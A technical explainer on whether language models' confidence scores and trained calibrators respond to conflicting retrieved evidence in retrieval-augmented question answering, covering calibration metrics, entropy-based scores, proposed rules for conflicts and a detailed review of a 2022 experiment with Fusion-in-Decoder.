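# Whether language models' confidence scores respond to conflicting evidence, and whether a trained calibrator can repair them

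## Knowledge conflicts, confidence scores and calibration

Many systems that answer questions with a language model first search for documents and then have the model write an answer from the results. The documents do not always agree. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tests several models on the question "Can exercise lower cholesterol?", together with two web pages. According to one page, exercise should be a key part of any plan to improve poor cholesterol numbers, while the other claims that it strengthens the heart but does not directly lower cholesterol. The model still has to answer yes or no (the benchmark counts yes as correct), and researchers can use various methods to extract a number for how likely that answer is to be right.

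In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) found that conflicting evidence barely changed the confidence scores of retrieval systems. They also tested whether a calibrator, a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answer is correct, could supply better scores. The systems they tested are several generations old, so answers for current models have to come from later tests.

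### Answering from retrieved passages

This design is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), after a 2020 paper by Lewis, Perez and colleagues, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A retriever turned the question and every passage into vectors and picked the few passages whose vectors best matched the question's. A generator, a language model with 400 million parameters, then read the question together with each of these passages and wrote an answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Conventional systems now put all the retrieved documents into the model's input together, as *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes. The search modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude follow the same general plan with web pages.

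A model given retrieved documents can still use its parametric knowledge, which is whatever it can answer from its trained weights with no documents in the prompt. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that only copied from passages would have scored zero on those questions.

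A knowledge conflict is a disagreement about the answer, either between two retrieved passages or between a passage and the model's parametric knowledge. The cholesterol pages are an example of the first kind. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) gives an example of the second, in which a search engine advised users in May 2024 to add glue to pizza sauce. The advice was faithful to a retrieved page, but that page was a joke in a forum thread, and Pham Van and Tran consider the model's own knowledge better than the page. The survey literature also lists a third kind, where a model gives different answers to rewordings of the same question, but it can occur without documents and is not covered here.

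For *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had expert annotators read the search results for 458 questions, about nine results per question. The annotators found differing answers for 297 questions, but in 115 of those the answers were compatible ("CI" in police language can mean a confidential informant or a circle inspector). The remaining 182 questions, 40% of the total, had a real disagreement. This percentage is not an estimate for ordinary searches, because the questions came from datasets already known for conflicts. Pham Van and Tran quote a higher figure from Yuan and colleagues (2026), who found that 57% of web queries retrieve contradicting paragraphs.

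How confident a model should be when sources conflict depends on why they conflict. Of the 182 questions, 115 involved conflicting opinions or research findings, 62 involved outdated pages, and only 5 involved misinformation. For example, pages on how many countries recognise same-sex marriage gave 35, 37 or 38, depending on their date. A model that reliably picks the newest page can answer such a question correctly, so it has good reason to be confident despite the conflict. When sources differ in opinion, there may be no single correct answer, which would make it impossible to check the model's confidence against its accuracy.

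Experiments on confidence therefore mostly need questions with one accepted answer, and researchers often create the conflict themselves. In entity substitution, they replace the answer in a passage with another name, date or number of the same type. For example, Chen and colleagues edited a passage about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, to change the year the team won its division from 1995 to 1936. This method gives researchers tight control over what changes, but the wrong answers it produces are sometimes less plausible than anything a real search would return.

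### Where a confidence score comes from

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives its generation probability,

$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = P(w_1 \mid x)\cdot P(w_2 \mid x, w_1)\cdots P(w_T \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{T-1}),$$

with $x$ for the input, passages included, and $w_1$ to $w_T$ for the $T$ tokens of the answer. Of all the scores in use it is the only one that exists without any further step. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that researchers often take its $T$-th root so that long answers do not look doubtful merely for being long.

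Another way is to sample, say, twenty answers to the same input and take the fraction that agree, which takes twenty times as much computation. A third score comes from showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true or false, and taking the probability the model puts on "True". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) named this score P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Stated confidence is simpler still, since the prompt just asks the model to write down a figure such as 80%. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) point out in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* that the model also generates the text "80%" with some probability, and that it is unclear which of the two numbers to believe.

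All of these scores use the answering model as it is. A calibrator is a separate model, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, that estimates the probability that a new answer is correct. It can use the question, the answer and the scores above, or the answering model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A small classifier trained on hidden states is called a probe, and it is a calibrator if it predicts correctness. Because a calibrator learns from examples, its estimates may be wrong under distribution shift, when it is used on data that differ from its training data.

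According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, so the two scores are not interchangeable. A result about "the model's confidence" means little unless the reader knows which score the experimenters used.

### Calibration, discrimination and conflict sensitivity

A model's confidence scores are calibrated if they match its accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration is a property of a group of answers, not of any single answer. Calibrated scores may still not help identify which answers are wrong. For example, a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers all have the same score.

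The common summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

ECE depends somewhat on how the predictions are binned. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while Han and colleagues used ten bins of equal width, so small differences in ECE between papers deserve little weight.

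The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both measures. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also rewards a score for telling right answers from wrong ones.

That ability is discrimination, and its usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins:

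$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-})\bigr),$$

with $s$ the score, $x^{+}$ a correct case and $x^{-}$ an incorrect one, and with ties counting half. A coin flip gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order counts, so lowering every confidence by the same amount leaves AUROC exactly where it was.

Conflict sensitivity is how much a confidence score changes when conflicting evidence is added and the question stays the same. Han and colleagues measure it as the average shift in confidence per question. Chen and colleagues measure the share of questions on which confidence dropped at all. This is a cruder measure because a fall from 0.90 to 0.89 counts the same as a fall from 0.90 to 0.30.

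Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with confidence 0.9, and nine are right. Accuracy equals confidence, so the gap is 0. Then someone adds a contradicting passage to each input, and only six answers are right. If confidence stays at 0.9, the gap becomes 0.3. The table shows this case and four other ways the score might respond, with the same six answers right throughout.

| Score after the conflict | Mean change | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
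|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all ten | 0 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 for all ten | −0.30 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 for all ten | −0.60 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 for five (four right), 0.4 for five (two right) | −0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 for the six right, 0.1 for the four wrong | −0.74 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

The rows with 0.9 and 0.3 throughout have identical ECE, Brier and AUROC, although the first score ignored the conflict and the second overreacted to it. Only the change from the original 0.9 distinguishes them. The drop to 0.6 restores calibration but gives no way to identify the four wrong answers. In the last row, the scores rank the answers perfectly but are far too low to be read as probabilities. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) reports a more extreme case, with a perfect AUROC and no confidence above 0.001.

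A score can also be calibrated without responding to conflict at all. Put the ten answers from before the conflict together with the ten from after it, and attach 0.75 to every one. Fifteen of the twenty are right, so ECE is 0, yet the score has not moved while accuracy fell by 0.3. Li and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. For each question $i$ they consider $m_i$ versions with different evidence. Each version has a confidence $c$ and a true success probability $p^*$, meaning the chance that the model answers correctly from that evidence. The squared error then splits exactly in two:

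$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c-p^*)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_i\bigl[(\bar c_i-\bar p^*_i)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_i\Bigl[\frac{1}{2m_i^2}\sum_{s,t}\delta_{st}^2\Bigr].$$

Bars denote averages over the versions of one question, and $\delta_{st}$ is the change in confidence between versions $s$ and $t$ minus the change in success. The first term is therefore the error in the score's estimate of each question's overall difficulty, and the second is the error in how the score responds to the evidence. Calibration does not constrain the second term. If success falls from 0.9 to 0.6 on every question while the score stays at 0.75, the first term is 0 and the second is the whole error, 0.0225.

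The theorem also implies that confidence should fall as much as the success rate does, so more sensitivity to conflict is not always better. If a model still picks the right passage nine times in ten when passages conflict, its confidence score should not drop.

A conflict can change a model's ECE without changing its confidence scores. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, note that for a score with the constant value $q$ and a model with accuracy $a$, ECE is $|a-q|$, so it changes with accuracy. Conflicts usually lower accuracy, which raises an overconfident model's ECE even if its scores stay the same. The same drop can lower an underconfident model's ECE. If a model always gives 0.6, its ECE is 0.3 when nine of ten answers are right and 0 when a conflict reduces that to six. AUROC has a similar problem because it depends on which answers are compared.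 If accuracy again falls from nine in ten to six in ten, but confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.6, AUROC is 0.5 within each set of ten answers and 0.7 over all twenty, because the less accurate set has the lower score.

In practice, confidence scores are mainly used for selective answering, where the system answers if the score passes a threshold and abstains otherwise. The right threshold depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. Pham Van and Tran give 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for an abstention. An answer with probability $q$ of being right then earns $2q-1$ points on average, so the system should answer when $q$ is above one half. With the scores of 0.8 and 0.4 in the table, the system answers five questions, gets four right and earns three points. If every score is 0.9, it answers all ten questions and earns two points.

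If a wrong answer loses four points, the confidence threshold for answering rises to 0.8. The system still gives all ten answers if its score stayed at 0.9, for a net loss of ten points, but gives none and loses nothing if its score fell to 0.6, even though the two scores have the same AUROC.

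## What generation probability measures, and what it should do when sources disagree

### From tokens to answers

Generation probability comes from how a language model generates text. For each next token, the model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and sum to 1.

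Suppose a model has to name the year in which the Buffalo Bills last won their division, and it writes years as two tokens. If "19" has probability 0.9, and "95" has probability 0.8 after "19", the model writes "1995" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Longer answers add more factors to the product. The marker that ends an answer also counts as a token, so the probabilities of all complete answers sum to 1. Generation probability is therefore a real probability, but it is the probability that the model writes this exact text, not the probability that the Bills won in 1995.

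Each additional token can only lower the product of token probabilities. If each token has probability 0.95, a two-token answer gets 0.90 and a ten-token answer gets 0.60. Length normalisation, which takes the $T$-th root of the product for an answer of $T$ tokens, gives both answers 0.95. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) note in *Semantic Uncertainty* that this step has little theoretical justification. It assumes that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which may be false for trivia questions with short reference answers. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) also warns that normalisation can introduce a new bias.

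Normalisation can also hide a conflict. Suppose a model writes a ten-token sentence about the Bills in which one token in the year has probability 0.5 and the other nine have probability 1. The product is 0.5, but the normalised score, its tenth root, is 0.93. When two passages disagree about a date or a name, most of the uncertainty is similarly limited to one or two tokens. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) explains that some scores, such as MARS and TokenSAR, therefore give more weight to the tokens that matter most for the meaning.

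### Entropy over answers and over meanings

Generation probability rates a single answer. Predictive entropy rates the input instead, by how widely the model's possible answers $r$ spread:

$$H(x)=-\sum_{r}P(r\mid x)\ln P(r\mid x).$$

The entropy of a model's answers is 0 if the model always writes the same answer and $\ln k$ if $k$ answers are equally likely. Nobody can list every possible answer, so researchers estimate entropy by sampling some answers and averaging their negative log-probabilities.

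Entropy over texts treats different wordings as different answers. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94, exactly as it would be if the second answer were "Rome". Semantic entropy first adds up the probabilities of answers that mean the same, and then takes the entropy over these groups $c$:

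$$p(c\mid x)=\sum_{r\in c}P(r\mid x),\qquad SE(x)=-\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\ln p(c\mid x).$$

The groups now have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. To form the groups, a smaller language model checks whether two answers, each read together with the question, imply each other. Kuhn and colleagues compared its judgments with their own 300 labels and found that it was correct 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another. It can still make mistakes when one answer is more detailed than the other. In a later test, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" into separate groups, which made the answering model look uncertain about a date it had right.

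That later test comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for ordinary entropy. Farquhar and colleagues also used a version that needs no token probabilities and only counts how many sampled answers fall into each group. If the samples come from the model's unmodified probabilities, the share that agrees with an answer approaches $p(c\mid x)$ as the number of samples grows, so agreement between samples estimates the generation probability of a meaning rather than of a particular wording.

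### Why a likely answer need not be true

All of these scores are functions of $P(r\mid x)$, so they describe what the model would write. They predict correctness only if the model's wrong answers tend to be less probable than its right ones, which depends on why the model makes mistakes.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations, from errors that a model has learned. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Entropy detects confabulations like this one because the answers vary. A model that has learned a common misconception gives the same wrong answer every time, with a probability near 1 and an entropy near 0. According to *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), errors that vary between samples become much rarer as models grow, while errors that repeat stay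 as frequent or become more so. Probability and entropy therefore miss a larger share of the errors as models grow.

Retrieval can also make a model consistently wrong. If a false passage dominates the input, the model may copy the passage's answer in every sample, even if its answers would have varied without the passage.

### A toy model of a vanishing conflict

Take a reader with two passages about the Bills. Passage A gives the year as 1995, passage B gives it as 1936, and each passage alone would make the reader certain of its year. The reader gives A a relevance score of 3 and B a score of 0, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and mixes the two predictions:

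$$P(1995\mid x)=\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3}+e^{0}}\cdot 1+\frac{e^{0}}{e^{3}+e^{0}}\cdot 0=\frac{20.1}{21.1}\approx 0.95.$$

The passages are split evenly, but the answer has probability 0.95. If both passages had given 1995, the probability would have been 1, so the contradiction lowers it by only 0.05. The conflict doesn't show up in the entropy either, and grouping answers by meaning does not help because the two years mean different things.

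| Difference in relevance score | Probability of A's answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The weights depend only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 103 and 100 also give 0.95, so two highly relevant passages can get the same weights as one relevant passage and one poor one. The weights have to sum to 1, so any weight B loses goes to A and none is left to represent the disagreement. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) calls this "normalizing conflict away" and proposes carrying unresolved conflict into a separate measure of uncertainty.

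A conflict can raise confidence. Suppose B is vaguely worded, and a reader given only B assigns 1936 a probability of just 0.6. Adding A makes the reader at least 0.95 confident in 1995. Han and colleagues observed a similar effect in four real models, which became more certain when a correct document was added to an incorrect one.

The toy model is a small version of the system built by Lewis and colleagues. That system weights each passage by the exponential of its match score with the question, multiplies the weight by the probability of the answer given that passage, and sums the products over passages. Systems that read all passages in one input have no such explicit weights, so the toy model is only an analogy for them.

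Some evidence suggests that the analogy holds. Chen and colleagues tested a system that read 100 passages together, of which about 17 on average contained the correct answer. When they replaced the answer in all but the three passages that received the most attention from the model, the system still gave the original answer to 69% of the questions and the replacement to only 12%. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) found that relevance to the question influenced models much more than style did. Adding a line at the top of a web page saying that the text was about the question made models give that page's answer substantially more often, while features such as scientific references had a neutral or negative effect. In the toy model, such a line would raise the passage's score, and therefore the probability of its answer, without adding evidence.

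Still, 0.95 could be about right if A came from the league's records and B from a page full of errors. Whether the reader is overconfident depends on how conflicting passages should affect confidence, and researchers have proposed several rules for that.

### Five axioms for a single, truthful context

Soudani and colleagues compare a model's answer without documents, $r_1$, with its answer after it reads a context $c$, $r_2$. They write $U_1$ and $U_2$ for the uncertainty of these answers. For a question $q$, $c\models(q,r)$ means that a human could infer from the context that $r$ is correct, $c\perp(q,r)$ that a human could infer it is incorrect, and $c\,\#\,(q,r)$ that the context gives no information either way. Answers with the same meaning are equivalent, $r_1\equiv r_2$. The five axioms are:

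| What happens | Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model keeps its answer and the context supports it | $r_1\equiv r_2,\ c\models(q,r_2)$ | $U_1>U_2$ |
| 2. The model keeps its answer and the context contradicts it | $r_1\equiv r_2,\ c\perp(q,r_2)$ | $U_1<U_2$ |
| 3. The model switches from a contradicted answer to a supported one | $r_1\not\equiv r_2,\ c\perp(q,r_1),\ c\models(q,r_2)$ | $U_1>U_2$ |
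| 4. The model switches from a supported answer to a contradicted one | $r_1\not\equiv r_2,\ c\models(q,r_1),\ c\perp(q,r_2)$ | $U_1<U_2$ |
| 5. The model keeps its answer and the context is unrelated | $r_1\equiv r_2,\ c\,\#\,(q,r_1)$ | $U_1\approx U_2$ |

Suppose a model names Wembley as Manchester United's stadium when given no documents, and then reads a passage that names Old Trafford. If it sticks with Wembley, its uncertainty should rise (axiom 2). If it switches to Old Trafford, its uncertainty should fall (axiom 3). So even in this framework, a conflict between a passage and parametric knowledge should not always lower the model's confidence.

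Axioms 3 and 4 follow from the premise that every false answer should carry more uncertainty than every true one. Over a whole test set, this requires an AUROC of 1, which is an ideal rather than a realistic pass mark. The other three axioms rest on intuition. None of the scores that Soudani and colleagues tested satisfied all five axioms, even on average.

The axioms assume that the context is factually correct and does not contradict itself about the question. The second assumption rules out conflicts between passages. Without it, a context with one passage for Old Trafford and one for Wembley would both support and contradict either answer, so axioms 1 and 2 would require uncertainty to fall and rise at once. Soudani and colleagues also acknowledge that no axiom covers a model that switches between two answers when the context contradicts both.

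In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) start from similar requirements in Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how evidence should change degrees of belief. Evidence $E$ confirms a hypothesis $H$ if $P(H\mid E)>P(H)$, disconfirms it if $P(H\mid E)<P(H)$, and is irrelevant if the two are equal. They also require stronger evidence to produce higher confidence, and they count reputable sources as stronger than anonymous posts and recent findings as stronger than old ones. Soudani and colleagues have no such requirement because they assume every context is true.

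Kim and colleagues' definitions also keep $H$ fixed, while axioms 3 and 4 compare two different answers. An experiment on conflict can therefore measure either the probability of a fixed answer or confidence in whichever answer the reader gives. Adding passage A to the vague passage B in the toy model lowers the probability of 1936 from 0.6 to 0.03, but raises confidence in the reader's answer from 0.6 to at least 0.95. Chen and colleagues tracked the probability of a fixed answer, the original correct one.

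### Abstain, fall back or weigh the sources

Chen and colleagues propose that a system should answer only if its passages do not conflict and its answer matches the reference answer. They reason that users should learn about the competing answers, and that a system has to detect a conflict before it can report one. But a calibrator trained on this rule estimates the probability that the answer is correct and the passages do not conflict, rather than just the probability that the answer is correct. Even if a model picks the right passage nine times in ten when passages conflict, the training target for all of those answers is 0.

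Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, propose a rule they call Conflict Independence. If some retrieved passages support a false answer, the model should return roughly the answer and confidence it would have had with no documents:

$$f(q,\text{passages})\approx f(q,\varnothing).$$

Liu and colleagues argue that a model often cannot determine which passage is correct, so it should treat contradictory passages as no signal. A model that was 90% confident before it received any documents would then remain 90% confident. They present the rule as a cautious fallback for calibration, and concede that the passages may be right and the model's knowledge out of date. The rule is also difficult to apply in practice because its condition refers to false passages, while a deployed model can detect only that passages disagree.

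Pham Van and Tran reject any fixed rule. They consider conflicts between the answer from the context and the answer from parametric knowledge, of which at most one is right. Let $\rho_c$ and $\rho_m$ be the shares of conflicts in which the context and the model, respectively, are right, and let $E$ be everything the system can observe. Bayes' rule gives

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{context right}\mid E)}{P(\text{model right}\mid E)}=\ln\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_m}+\ln\frac{P(E\mid\text{context right})}{P(E\mid\text{model right})}.$$

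The first term on the right is a prior, which depends on where the system is used, and the second is evidence about the particular case. The size of the disagreement does not help estimate the second term. Pham Van and Tran measured how far a Llama model's predictions with and without a false context diverged. The average divergence was 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong, so it could be used to detect a conflict but not to decide which side to believe.

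Pham Van and Tran give a correct answer 1 point, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. With no evidence beyond the prior, always following the context earns an average of $2\rho_c-1$ points per conflict, and always following the model earns $2\rho_m-1$, where $\rho_c$ and $\rho_m$ are the shares of conflicts in which the context and the model are right. If the context is right in 70% of conflicts and the model in 20%, the two policies earn 0.4 and −0.6 points. If each is right in 40%, both policies lose 0.2 points and abstaining is better. The best policy therefore depends on how often each source is right in a given deployment.

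Their correction for the prior uses log-odds, $\operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If a system is calibrated where a share $\pi_0$ of contexts is right, and then moves to a setting where the share is $\pi$, the probability $P$ of an answer taken from the context becomes $P'$:

$$\operatorname{logit}P'=\operatorname{logit}P+\operatorname{logit}\pi-\operatorname{logit}\pi_0.$$

For example, if an answer has probability 0.4 in a setting where 25% of contexts are right, the correction raises it to 0.95 in a setting where 90% are right and lowers it to 0.10 where 5% are. The correction is exact only if the two settings differ just in the proportion of right contexts, so that right contexts look the same in both settings and so do wrong ones.

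### When one source is plainly unreliable

One of the few cases of misinformation that Cattan and colleagues found concerns the release date of the fifth season of *Prison Break*. One page lists the premiere as April 4, 2017 and the final episode as May 30. Another lists May 30 as the release date. The second page probably gives the date of the finale by mistake, so a reader who sees both pages has little reason to doubt the April date.

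The log-odds approach extends to this case. Suppose that exactly one of the two dates is right, that the first page is reliable with probability $a$ and the second with probability $b$, and that the model without documents gives the April date probability $m$. If the three err independently, then

$$\operatorname{logit}P(\text{April})=\operatorname{logit}m+\operatorname{logit}a-\operatorname{logit}b.$$

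Independence is a strong assumption, since a model may have learned its date from the same websites. With $m=0.6$ and $a=0.95$, confidence is 0.97 before the second page is added. The table shows each rule's result afterwards, including that of the toy reader with relevance scores of 3 and 0.

| Rule | Second page equally reliable ($b=0.95$) | Second page no better than a coin toss ($b=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
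| Weigh by relevance (toy reader) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Abstain on any conflict | no answer | no answer |
| Fall back on parametric knowledge | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Weigh by reliability | 0.60 | 0.97 |

When the pages are equally reliable, they cancel out and the model's own 0.60 remains, as under Conflict Independence. Abstaining is also sensible if mistakes are harmful enough to put the threshold for answering above 0.60. But when the second page has no value as evidence, a rational reader stays at 0.97. Falling back to 0.60 discards the good page along with the bad one, and abstaining leaves a question with a clear answer unanswered.

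Under the guidelines from Cattan and colleagues, a model also should not abstain every time sources disagree. They recommend ignoring misinformation, preferring newer pages to outdated ones, and presenting both sides only when opinions or research findings differ. By that standard, withholding a single answer is right for 115 of their 182 real disagreements and wrong for the other 67.

The five axioms do not apply to the two pages together. Applying them to the false page alone violates their assumption that the context is true. If the model switches from the April date to May 30, axiom 3 requires it to become more certain of the wrong answer.

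The toy reader's 0.95 is about right when the conflicting page is worthless and much too high when that page is reliable. If the model has no view of its own ($m=0.5$), the formula for reliability is a softmax whose scores are the log-odds of each page's reliability. Scores of 3 and 0 would then mean that the pages are right 95% and 50% of the time. The toy reader's mistake is therefore to use relevance scores in place of these log-odds.

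Weighing by reliability gives the best results in the table, but only because $a$ and $b$ are known. With a single prior for a whole deployment, a joke in a forum gets the same weight as a health authority's website, so the system needs some evidence about each source. Models respond to such evidence. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations, attributed to invented sources. Eleven preferred both government agencies and newspapers to either private individuals or social media users.

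However, repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference. A copy should add nothing to a reader's confidence, because its errors are not independent of the original's. But in the toy model every copy adds weight, and twenty copies of passage B lower the probability of 1995 to one half.

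## The 2022 experiment on confidence under conflicting passages

### A precursor with one passage

Chen and colleagues extended an experiment from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), which used a single passage per question. That paper introduced the entity substitutions that later work copied. One of its edited passages says that the United States declared war on Taiwan, instead of Germany, in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in World War I, the model still answered Germany.

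The model was T5, an open language model from Google, which they had trained further on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question. They looked only at questions that it answered correctly from the unedited passage. Let $p_o$ be the share of these questions on which the model keeps its original answer after the edit, and $p_s$ the share on which it switches to the substitute. Their summary figure, the memorization ratio, compares the two:

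$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}.$$

In the result Chen and colleagues used for comparison, $p_o$ was 17% and $p_s$ was 47%, so the ratio was 27%. The model gave another answer on the remaining 36% of questions.

Longpre and colleagues also measured how often the model's confidence fell after the edit. It fell in 74% of cases when the original answer also occurred in the model's training data, in 64% when it did not, and in 69% on a separate set of questions about news articles. Confidence fell more often when the model gave a third answer (77–87% of cases) than when it accepted the substitute (52–70%). Longpre and colleagues considered the overall result mildly good news, because a system could abstain on many conflicts by setting a confidence threshold. They added that this only replaces wrong answers with no answers.

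### A reader with a hundred passages

Systems in use at the time read many passages per question, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with Fusion-in-Decoder, which Izacard and Grave introduced in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (2020). A retriever first picks 100 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. The encoder, the first half of a T5 model with 770 million parameters, converts each passage and the question into a list of vectors, separately from the other 99 passages. The decoder, the second half, then writes the answer token by token and can use the vectors of all 100 passages for every token. The model can therefore combine information from contradictory passages only in the decoder.

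Izacard and Grave reported that this reader correctly answered 51.4% of the questions in Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, and 67.6% of those in TriviaQA, which come from trivia and quiz-league websites. Both figures were records in 2020. The model is tiny by current standards. They trained it only on question answering after T5's general training on text.

Like their predecessors, Chen and colleagues kept only questions that the reader answered correctly from the unedited passages and that had a person, place, organisation, date or number as the answer. This filter removed about 60% of TriviaQA and 70–80% of Natural Questions, leaving about 2,500 questions from Natural Questions.

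Chen and colleagues first replaced the answer in every passage that contained it. The reader then gave the original answer to only 2.4% of the Natural Questions and 4.9% of the TriviaQA questions, far less than the 17% in the experiment with one passage. The difference seems to come from training. A reader trained on single passages benefits from memorizing answers because a retrieved passage contains the correct answer only about half the time, compared with 89% for a set of 100 passages. To separate the effect of training from that of the number of passages at test time, they tested readers on just one passage. A reader trained on 100 passages gave the original answer to 1.1% of questions, compared with 10.1% for a reader trained on one.

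### What the reader answered when passages disagreed

In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues changed the answer in 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the passages that contained it. On average, about 17 of the 100 passages contained the answer for Natural Questions and about 21 for TriviaQA, so changing half of them at random left roughly eight to eleven passages supporting the original answer and a similar number supporting the replacement.

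On Natural Questions, the reader kept the original answer in 52% of cases and switched to the substitute in 25%. On TriviaQA, the figures were 59% and 15%. The reader gave a third answer to about a quarter of the questions in both datasets.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the reader uses parametric knowledge to break ties. To test where this knowledge comes from, they separated questions whose answers appear in the reader's question-answering training data from questions whose answers do not. With half the passages changed, the memorization ratio on Natural Questions was 71% when the answer appeared in that data and 62% when it did not. Familiarity from this training thus explains part of the preference for the original answer, but the reader favoured that answer even without it. The rest could come from T5's earlier, general training or from clues to the original answer that the edit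 left in the passage.

Which passages were edited mattered at least as much as how many. When Chen and colleagues replaced the answer with a substitute in a random quarter of the passages that contained it, about 8% of the reader's answers changed. When they instead edited the quarter ranked highest by the retriever's score or by the reader's attention, about 30% changed. When they edited every passage except the one with the most attention, the reader still gave the original answer more often than the substitute (41% to 33%), even though an average of about 16 passages then contained the substitute.

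### How often confidence fell

Chen and colleagues then compared two confidence scores before and after the random edits. The first was the generation probability, without length normalisation. The second came from a calibrator whose inputs were the generation probability and an average of the encoder's vectors. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each score fell.

| Passages changed, of those with the answer | Natural Questions: generation probability | Natural Questions: calibrator | TriviaQA: generation probability | TriviaQA: calibrator |
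|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48 | 57 | 62 | 74 |
| 50% | 50 | 56 | 70 | 80 |
| 75% | 50 | 57 | 74 | 81 |
| 100% | 52 | 57 | 74 | 78 |

Chen and colleagues see "no clear connection" between the share of changed passages and confidence, and conclude that the model's own confidence cannot identify conflicts. This fits the Natural Questions results well, where generation probability fell on about half the questions, as it would if the edits moved it up or down at random. The reader's answers changed far more. On a subset of Natural Questions, it kept the original answer in 75% of cases when a quarter of the passages were changed, then in 52%, 28% and 2% as more were changed. Its accuracy fell sharply, while the share of questions with a lower generation probability rose by four points.

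"No clear connection" is too strong for TriviaQA, however. Generation probability fell on 62% of questions when a quarter of the passages were changed, and this share rose at every step, reaching 74% when all of them were changed.

A score that responds to disagreement between passages should fall most often in the middle rows, where only some of the passages with the original answer have been changed. Once all of them have been changed, those passages agree again, on the substitute, and only the conflict with parametric knowledge remains. A steady rise doesn't quite fit this pattern. Of the four, only the calibrator on TriviaQA has a visible peak in the middle rows, and its rate drops by just three points between the 75% and 100% rows. Generation probability fell at least as often when the edited passages all agreed as when they were split.

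The figures probably describe the reader's confidence in whichever answer it gives, although Chen and colleagues define the score as confidence in the correct answer. When all passages are changed, the reader almost never gives the original answer, so the probability of that answer must have fallen on nearly every question, but the table shows the score falling on only 52%. If so, it is reasonable that the score sometimes didn't fall, since a reader with no memory of the Bills' record should be sure of 1936 if every relevant passage gives that year.

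### Direction without size

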